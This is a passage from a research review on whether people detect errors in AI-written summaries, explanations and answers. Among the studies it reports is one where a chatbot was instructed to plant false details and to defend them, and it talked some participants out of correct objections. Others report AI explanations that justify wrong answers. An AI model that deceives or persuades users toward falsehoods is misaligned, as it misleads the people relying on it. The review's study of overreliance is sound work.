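Participants in the newer study could also do some limited checking by comparing answers. The survey showed the exchanges in a fixed order and, judging by their numbering, the wrong answer came second of three for every health problem, between two correct ones. Participants could go back and change their ratings after reading all three. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic normally gets one answer, with no correct version to compare it with, so 58% is probably an optimistic estimate for them.

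Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which people could talk to the chatbot, unlike in the previous two studies. Members of the public used leading models as medical assistants in ten clinical scenarios, and had to identify the condition and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers did not plant any errors. The users gave the right answers less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people who used whatever resources they normally would. These scores are based on people's final answers, so they do not show how often users noticed a wrong suggestion. A user who answered wrongly could have accepted a wrong suggestion, or overlooked or rejected a correct one.

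### Summarising an article with a faulty assistant

Readers with the source in front of them should find errors more easily. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word science article about sneezing. The participants were recruited at two universities and were 22 years old on average. They worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to include 11 false details and to stand by them if anyone objected. According to the article, for example, sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot wrote that it flushes out cells. Participants could not use a search engine, but every false detail conflicted with the article on their screen.

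The researchers scored each participant by the share of the 11 false details that remained in the finished summary. They charted the spread of these scores but gave no average, so the study gives no single figure for how many errors survived. Even an average would not have measured detection, because a participant who cut a sentence to save space could have removed its error without noticing it. The scores also exclude false alarms, where participants wrongly removed correct details.

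The study is more informative about what careful users did. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste. The researchers cut these records into 10- to 60-second stretches, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups in which users had kept unusually many or few errors.

In the summarising task, people who kept few errors tended to start by scrolling slowly through the article. This pattern appeared about 17 seconds into the task and again shortly before the three-minute mark. It never appeared in the groups that kept many errors. Later these careful readers placed the cursor at particular words and changed them. Some wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences.

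People who kept many errors scrolled quickly and pasted in long blocks of text. Several gave the chatbot the whole article, glanced over its summary and handed it in. One explained that after a rough review the summary seemed "basically consistent with the article". Changing 11 details in an account of sneezing leaves the general message intact, so a reader who compares only the general message will find that the summary matches the article.

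Reading the article first may not be why some participants caught more errors. Those who were more motivated or read faster could have been more likely both to read the article and to catch errors. Liu and colleagues also point out that a 15-minute limit pushes people towards quick methods whatever they think of the chatbot. Testing whether reading first helps would require an experiment that assigns some people to do it.

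In one of two other tasks, the same participants planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave them 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. This time they could search the web. The paper again reports no average for how many errors they caught. People who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, usually without editing it, while those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute.

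In the other task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a deliberately bad ranking, and participants did significantly worse with its help than alone. For example, experts rank a box of matches last on the moon because there is no air for them to burn in. People working alone in a pilot study ranked the matches about eleventh on average. The chatbot ranked them third, with a justification prepared.

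Some participants noticed the error but later accepted the chatbot's answer. Messages from people who ended up relying heavily on the chatbot include the correct objection "But there is no air on the moon?" They raised it with the chatbot that had made the mistake, and it defended its ranking. One participant recalled disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me". A normal chatbot might have backed down, but this one was instructed not to. Some current models correct themselves when challenged, though Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even advanced ones often stick to a wrong answer.

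### Judging analyses of marketing data

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether people catch more errors when they are told plainly that the errors are there. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Of the 26 participants, 18 said they already used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

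Virk and Liu asked the model Llama 3.1 eight business questions about 27 weeks of sales figures from a fictional television company. The model wrote and ran code to answer each question, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. The researchers edited the explanations where necessary to describe the code accurately. Each of the eight analyses had at least one flaw, and all the flaws were the model's own.

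Ten participants read the explanations and listed any shortcomings. Every task included a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, some of which may be hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Still, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some of those that could have led to a bad business decision.

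Participants missed some flaws that they could have spotted without knowing statistics. One question asked how much sales would rise if the company set the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed the problem. Another question asked why sales peaked on certain dates, and the AI's analysis did not account for holidays. Most participants missed this, although anyone who works in sales knows about holiday shopping. As with summaries, omissions were harder to spot than errors. When the AI chose extra factors to help predict sales, for example, no participant named any that it should have added.

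Other flaws were in how the AI reported its results. It judged one sales forecast by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales, and gave this as about 133,936,095. The square root of that number is about 11,600, so the forecast was typically off by roughly that much, in whatever units the company counted sales. That error could be large or small, depending on the usual size of sales. A reader who knows none of this can still notice that the number is impossible to interpret. One participant, a chief marketing officer, objected that there was no data to back up the results and that readers were "just supposed to trust" them. A marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies in the same analysis and thought that comparing two models was a productive idea.

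Participants also raised some mistaken objections. One thought the AI should have set aside more data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu do not report how common such mistakes were.

In a second survey, 18 new participants read clearer versions. When the explanation set out the AI's method as separate steps, eight of nine people noticed that it had tried only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, four of nine noticed. With nine people in each group, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The alternatives seemed to help on some tasks and overwhelm people on others. Some participants were clearly better at catching errors, but neither their professional experience nor the time they spent explained why.

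Participants received warnings, payment and direct instructions, so it is hard to blame these results on blind trust. Virk and Liu think they struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some also showed little interest in the methods and wanted charts and recommendations. Unlike the people summarising the sneezing article, participants had nothing to compare the explanation with, so even with the warnings they could only judge whether it seemed plausible.

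### Remembering an event one has seen

A reader who saw an event has evidence about it independent of any summary. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how well such evidence holds up when a summary contradicts it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers first measured how good AI summaries were. They used two 25-second animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and to write at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details. Two clips and one prompt are a poor basis for estimating how AI handles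 video in general, but the results show that a long, fluent summary can omit the most important event.

For the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips, and 328 passed the researchers' attention checks. The clips were nearly identical, but one showed a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary and took a test of 12 two-choice questions. When the summary named the correct sign, 83.6% of participants remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% when it named the wrong one. Participants had not simply forgotten the clip, since 96.6% correctly answered a question about whether it had been day or night.

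*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that participants were equally susceptible to errors in a summary whether they believed an AI or a person had written it. Those who trusted AI less or were more familiar with it were no less susceptible. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an earlier American experiment with a similar result, in which a chatbot that introduced small errors into a conversation increased people's false memories and reduced their correct ones.

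Some viewers will have forgotten the sign by the next day and relied on the summary they had just read, which gave them the right answer if it was accurate and the wrong one if it was misleading. The difference of 39 percentage points partly reflects this forgetting, so it does not mean that the summary overwrote the memories of 39% of viewers. But a person who has forgotten a detail is just as unable to notice that the summary is wrong as a person whose memory has changed.

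Participants in the experiment also answered questions about the clip and were not looking for errors in the summary. With a warning, they might have compared the summary with their memory more carefully. The researchers had introduced the error themselves, editing AI-written summaries so that everything fitted except the details that differed between the clips. Nobody tested whether viewers would notice that a summary had left out the collision, which was the models' own most common serious failure. Many viewers probably would, since it was the main event of the clip. That reason does not apply to small details, which can decide a dispute when they appear in a police report or the minutes of a meeting.

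### Experts and non-experts

None of these experiments gave experts and non-experts the same AI text and compared their detection rates, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from being a non-expert.

Shekar and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of experts and non-experts, because physicians and members of the public judged the same AI answers. The researchers used the physicians' judgements to class 44% of the answers as low accuracy, while the public found such answers about as valid as doctors' replies. But because the physicians' judgements determined which answers counted as inaccurate, the physicians caught every inaccurate answer by definition. A fair comparison would need a second group of physicians who had not helped to set the standard. The study does show that experts have biases too, since the physicians rated AI answers significantly higher when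 they did not know where the answers came from.

Other evidence comes from people's accounts of their own work. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people who use AI to analyse data, participants found false output especially hard to detect in fields they did not know well. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) concludes that people often need experience in data analysis to follow what an AI has done. Both studies support the idea that expertise helps, but neither measures how much.

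Expertise does not remove the problem. The experienced student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment still missed many of the wrong programs. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study overlooked a mistake about holidays. Their knowledge of the trade helped them little when the mistake appeared in an explanation of statistical methods. An AI summary of an unfamiliar topic can create the same difficulty, because readers may not recognise the part they could judge when unfamiliar material surrounds it.

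A study could measure the gap between experts and non-experts by asking readers from two fields, such as medicine and law, to look for errors in summaries from both. Each reader would be an expert on half the summaries and a non-expert on the other half, which would separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of being a careful reader.

### How the experiments differ from ordinary use

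Three of the studies used errors that the researchers had planted or requested. This let the researchers count exactly what people missed, but it limited the errors to false statements. None tested whether people notice omissions, which Virk and Liu's participants found harder. Their detection rates therefore probably overstate the share of a summary's faults that a non-expert would find.

Most of the models are also old. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, and Virk and Liu used a 2024 version of Llama. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. If obvious fabrications disappear first and omissions stay, people could catch a smaller share of the errors even as summaries improve.

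The participants had little at stake, since they judged imaginary symptoms and an imaginary company's sales and could lose at most a small bonus for a mistake. A person with real chest pain has a much stronger reason to look for a second source, and might catch more errors. But the participants also had time set aside for the task and were often told to take it seriously, whereas someone who asks for a summary at work may be trying to save that time.

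Errors were also far more common in these studies than they usually are. A third of the advice in Denecke and Gabarron's study was inaccurate, all eight analyses in Virk and Liu's had flaws, and the summary of the sneezing article contained 11 false details. By comparison, Google's AI Overviews were wrong on 9% of Oumi's questions in February 2026. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, so people may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare.

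A reader's suspicions are less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a reader marks 58% of wrong statements and 14% of correct ones, as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did. In a summary of 100 statements with 10 errors, this reader would catch about six errors and mark about 12 correct statements. If the summary contained only one error, the reader would mark about 14 statements, and looking them all up would give a 58% chance of finding the error.

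## Why readers accept summaries without checking them

Few readers would look up 14 statements for a 58% chance of finding one error. Some cannot check, like the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study. Many others could check but choose not to, like the people who glanced over a chatbot's summary of the sneezing article and handed it in. Often the reason is partly inability and partly choice. A non-expert who would need an hour to follow the source can check a summary, but few would spend that long.

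*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 66% of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes both people who did this once and people who always do it, and it covers all kinds of AI output. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, cites another survey in which knowledge workers said their critical thinking was moving from producing work to verifying it. The two surveys are compatible, since someone who checks most drafts can still let a few through, but both depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

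*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center research which found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results. Someone who opens none of the links has not compared the summary with its sources during that search. But clicks are a rough measure of checking, because a person who opens a link may just want to read more.

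### Weighing effort against benefit

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the expected benefit, often without being aware of it. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people in the United States, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. Anyone can check an exit by tracing the path, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the results.

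When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong answers in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed path was drawn on the maze, because they could see whether the line crossed a wall. Writing out the same path in words ("left, up, right") made no detectable difference. In another version, the line changed colour where it crossed a wall, and participants accepted no wrong answers, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

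The experiments show that people who are able to check do so more when checking is easier or pays better. However, a maze is simpler than a summary because it has one right exit, and the participants had practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes.

The account implies that a reader will tend to check when:

chance of a material error × chance that checking finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

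Suppose a summary has a 10% chance of containing a material error that would waste two hours of the reader's time. An expert who would find the error 90% of the time saves about 11 minutes on average by checking, so a five-minute check is worthwhile. A non-expert who would find it half the time saves six minutes on average, and may need 30 minutes to follow the source. Non-experts therefore have less to gain from checking, even though they are less able to judge the summary from its text alone. Real readers don't do this calculation, and they can misjudge any of these quantities.

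Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. Participants who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked parts of the summary, for instance when it conflicted with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them without checking. Visani Scozzi and colleagues attribute this to participants' belief that chatbots are good at summarising and their judgement that checking was not worth the effort. Only four participants summarised papers, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

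Six of the 16 readers noticed inaccuracies but left them uncorrected. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because understanding the data was the purpose of the task. Several others put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis or a paper. Waiting spares them from checking material they never use, but by the time they write, they may have forgotten which of their beliefs came from an unchecked summary.

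### Fluent text seems truer

Readers judge how likely a text is to contain errors partly by how it reads. Feigh cites research finding that people consider material more credible, and so more likely to be true, when it is easy to read. Scharrer and colleagues describe experiments in which readers of easy texts also felt less need to ask an expert. When a person writes clearly, that is at least some evidence that they understood the subject. A chatbot's fluency is much weaker evidence, because it can write false statements as fluently as true ones.

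*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) describes what some researchers call "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's reasoning with very little thought of their own. The researchers argue this is particularly common when the AI's answer is fluent and confident.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that readers responded to the form of an answer as well as its style. Chatbots often began by paraphrasing the question, which led participants to expect the rest to address it. Some cited papers had titles that matched the question but contents that did not, which participants discovered only when they opened them. Properly formatted academic references reassured some participants, but others had seen invented references before and became suspicious.

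Awkward or surprising wording led some participants to check. One returned to the original paper because the summary did not seem to use its authors' language, and two others looked up statements that struck them as too bold. If odd wording prompts people to check, they will check less as chatbots' writing improves, even if their accuracy does not.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object are much more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards.

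Part of the effect may be reasonable, because as errors become rarer, a reader should need stronger evidence before marking a statement as wrong. This leads to fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Inattention also seems to matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which the target appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

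The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one helped people detect more rare targets. It used short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Rewards can help, as the effort and benefit account would predict. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

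If people read AI summaries the way they search images, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate. This is an inference, because the experiments used images, not AI text. Rare errors could be even harder to catch in text, because a reader does not know what form an error will take, whereas an airport screener knows what a knife looks like. But reading may also differ from visual search in ways that make errors easier to catch.

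Some evidence suggests that people also rely more on AI output when they see fewer errors in it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment in which 577 people worked with AI-generated diagrams that contained errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The experiment did not test whether people overlook more of the mistakes made by a more accurate AI. In Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, a participant who had previously been given inaccurate quotations checked one, found it correct, and left the next two unchecked.

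Readers who catch a smaller share of errors can still be better off if their summaries contain fewer errors. If a summary contains ten errors and its reader catches 70% of them, three remain. If a better summary contains one error and its reader has a 40% chance of catching it, an average of 0.6 remain. The second reader ends up with fewer false beliefs on average, which is an improvement unless the remaining error is much more serious. But checking removes an average of only 0.4 errors from the better summary, compared with seven from the other, so the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on the AI.

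### Judgement tires

A long summary may contain dozens of statements, and people may judge the later ones less accurately. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate short pieces of news, nearly all of them AI-written, on a scale from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 pieces and declined after about 30.

The evidence for this decline is thin. Half of the participants rated 12 pieces or fewer, so few can have reached 30. The paper also reports a minimum of five judgements per person, but its total of 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people averages just over two each.

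Tired participants also erred in an unexpected direction, increasingly rating the news as fake. A tired reader of a summary might behave differently. Loth and colleagues' participants had to rate every item, whereas someone reading a summary accepts a statement by doing nothing and has to make an effort to question it. Participants also didn't have to look anything up, so it is unclear how quickly people tire of checking, which takes more work than rating.

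### Influence that readers do not notice

A reader who doubts a summary can still form an impression from it. Wang and colleagues asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying each of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each stage, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings. The researchers had edited Amazon's AI summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative, so the summary often contradicted the reviews.

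Overall, the AI summaries had no more influence than the reviews, and when the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. But a summary influenced people much more when they saw it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Amazon puts the AI summary first, so shoppers can correct a misleading first impression only if they go on to read the reviews.

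Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

This conclusion is less secure than the finding about order, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and because helpfulness is not the same as influence. A shopper could reasonably find the reviews more helpful even if the summary, which came first, changed their rating more. The percentages are also not fully consistent. The paper reports that the summary had more influence in about 28% of cases, and it gives the same figure for cases in which the summary had more influence but people ranked the reviews higher. The second figure should be smaller unless people never recognised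 the summary's influence, and they evidently sometimes did, since their rankings matched the more influential source in about two-thirds of cases.

People overlook other influences in the same way. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but while the students admitted being influenced, the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

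An AI summary can also change what people decide by changing the tone of its source. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means summary readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

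The researchers had chosen reviews whose tone the AI had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), tested four small or older models on 1,000 Amazon reviews. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a distorted summary can sway people, but not how often that happens. Those who read the summaries did not see the original reviews, so they could not have noticed the change.

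### Whether warnings solve the problem

Chatbots commonly display a note that they can make mistakes. Many readers already believe this and rely on the output anyway. Nine of the 16 researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed said they did not trust chatbots but used them because they were useful. Wang and colleagues' participants generally ranked the AI summaries well below the reviews, and one wrote "I listen to people over AI", but the summaries still changed participants' ratings. In the car accident experiment, people who trusted AI less were just as susceptible to a false detail in a summary.

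Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that making already sceptical people more sceptical will help. They suggest, but have not tested, making readers aware of the influence instead, for instance by showing them afterwards which source influenced them most.

Advice to check can also fail to change what people do. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, MIT News) describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines and images. The researchers concluded that a fifth of the participants had drifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One participant who described this shift also recalled the chatbots urging them to check several sources.

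Knowing more about AI does not reliably protect people either. Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that politically biased chatbots had slightly less influence on people with prior knowledge of AI. But PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI were more confident in their answers and worse at judging how well they had done.

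The effort and benefit account helps explain why a general warning may do little. A warning can raise a reader's estimate of the chance of an error, but it does not make checking easier. The non-expert in the earlier example expected a 30-minute check to save six minutes. If a warning doubled their estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 20%, the expected saving would rise to 12 minutes, which is still less than the check would take. The same warning also appears beside both accurate and inaccurate summaries, so it is not evidence against any particular statement. Readers who take it seriously may become more suspicious of everything, raising more false alarms as well as catching more errors.

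A warning should help more when readers greatly underestimate the risk, or when it points them to a quick check. For example, someone who learns that chatbots sometimes invent statistics can take a few seconds to search the source for a figure.

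## Whether sources, explanations and second opinions help

Most statements take longer to check than a single figure, because the reader has to find the right passage and understand it. Several aids now do part of that work. Some chatbots link to their sources, some products quote the passages behind an answer, and any chatbot will explain its reasoning or check another chatbot's work on request. Most of these aids save time, but some make readers worse at catching errors.

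### The full article, quoted passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three of these aids. They used three articles about threatened species from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They had a language model answer five questions about each article, such as where the study took place and what it found, and then asked it for plausible wrong answers. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse. In that study, giving predators other food cut the share of capercaillie nests they raided from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that the feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. Someone who knows nothing about capercaillie has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

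In the study, 162 members of the American public each judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the question and the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups: 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a participant who accepted everything would have scored about 70%, so accuracy says little about how many errors people caught. The paper's averages are enough to work that out. Accuracy counts the correct answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the correct answers they accepted and the wrong ones they accepted. Subtracting acceptance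 from accuracy removes the correct answers:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × detection rate − 0.3 × (1 − detection rate)

Solving for the detection rate gives:

detection rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. A similar calculation, which adds accuracy and acceptance instead of subtracting one from the other, gives the false alarm rate.

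| Aid | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate (calculated) | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three quoted passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If the true share was 28% or 32%, the detection rates would change by about two points at most. Irons and colleagues also chart accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their statistical tests are consistent with the calculation. The explanation group did far worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups. The researchers do not report a significant difference between the article and passage groups, so the seven-point gap between them may be due to chance. The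 passage group also rejected more of the correct answers, and the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by about 65 points in both the article and passage groups.

In a summary of 100 statements with 10 errors, a reader with passages would, at these rates, catch eight errors and wrongly mark 14 correct statements. A reader with explanations would catch four errors and wrongly mark two correct statements. That reader would have fewer statements to look up but would still believe six of the errors.

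The participants would not have noticed the problem themselves. The explanation group was as confident in its judgements as the other two groups, at about 4 on a five-point scale. Although all three groups judged answers of the same quality, the explanation group trusted the AI that wrote them more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

Answers that resembled summaries were harder to judge than single facts. Irons and colleagues separated short answers, such as a location, from answers that listed several points or condensed a finding. On the short answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between aids. On the longer ones, people were less accurate and less confident overall, and those with the full article did significantly better than those with the explanation. They also scored higher than those with passages, though that difference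 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but one plausible reason for the result is that a location appears in one sentence, whereas a list of threats to an animal may draw on the whole article, and three paragraphs may not cover it.

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who hardly opened these aids, so the experiment shows what the aids do for people who use them. It was also a hard test of the explanation, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes the AI explained why the answer was wrong instead, so it may have pointed out some of the errors that this group caught. Someone who asks a chatbot "why is this right?" is in much the same position as these participants, and may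 get a fairer check by asking "is this right?"

### Evidence and verdicts

A reader can find errors in a summary by comparing it with a quoted source passage, because the passage contains the same words whether the summary is right or wrong. An explanation is less useful for this, because an AI that sets out to justify an answer will usually produce something convincing even when the answer is wrong. By the threshold described earlier, a convincing explanation should hardly change a reader's mind, since it is not much more likely to accompany a correct answer than a wrong one. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) warns that a good explanation of a wrong answer can leave people performing worse.

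Irons and colleagues draw a similar distinction from research on automation. Machines that gather information often help people, but those that also recommend a decision tend to make people less attentive and less able to notice mistakes.

To test the distinction, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted what it found, reasoned about it and gave a verdict (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They asked online workers to judge sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The workers could do their own research, and each group saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least sure, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

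Without help, workers judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Workers who saw this evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict were correct 79.3% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Search results without the quotations made no detectable difference.

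By a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Quotations may therefore help most when someone is new to checking, like most people who look up an unfamiliar topic.

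Ordinary chatbots usually give links rather than quotations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw AI answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

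| What accompanied the AI's answer | Accepted when the answer was correct | Accepted when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was correct or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but most of this protection against wrong answers disappeared when an answer had both links and an explanation, as chatbot summaries normally do.

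Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for all of the difference. Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, whereas in Oumi's February test, the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews fully supported fewer than half of the correct answers.

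Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people reject wrong answers. The wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America, so a reader needed only arithmetic to catch the mistake. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

### When explanations help

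Explanations can help people catch errors if they already have some way of testing them. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. A simple AI suggested an answer and, for half of the participants, highlighted the words that most influenced it. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI.

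On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared for the hardest ones, where highlights may even have made people more accepting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who roughly knows the answer can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, while someone who is unsure has nothing to compare them with. The finding may not fully apply to chatbots, because the highlights showed how a classifier reached its result and were not written reasoning.

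The biography result also seems to conflict with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a drawn path reduced overreliance on the AI in the hardest mazes. But the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes effort to solve, though anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. Choosing between two plausible professions takes knowledge that more effort may not supply. Checking a long summary of a familiar subject mostly takes effort, as the mazes did, and an explanation that points to the right place can reduce it. Checking a summary of an unfamiliar subject often takes knowledge the reader lacks, as the biographies did.

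*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that written explanations clearly helped people who used an AI to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its answer recovered from the error 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw its explanation recovered 47.5% of the time, which is still less than half. They also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The explanations may have helped because LSAT questions test reasoning about a text that the reader has in front of them, so the reader can compare each step with the text. People who have only a summary can't do this.

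People can also follow an argument without noticing its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in an AI's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were poor at noticing missing steps, just as readers of summaries are poor at noticing missing facts.

### Judging claims from summarised evidence

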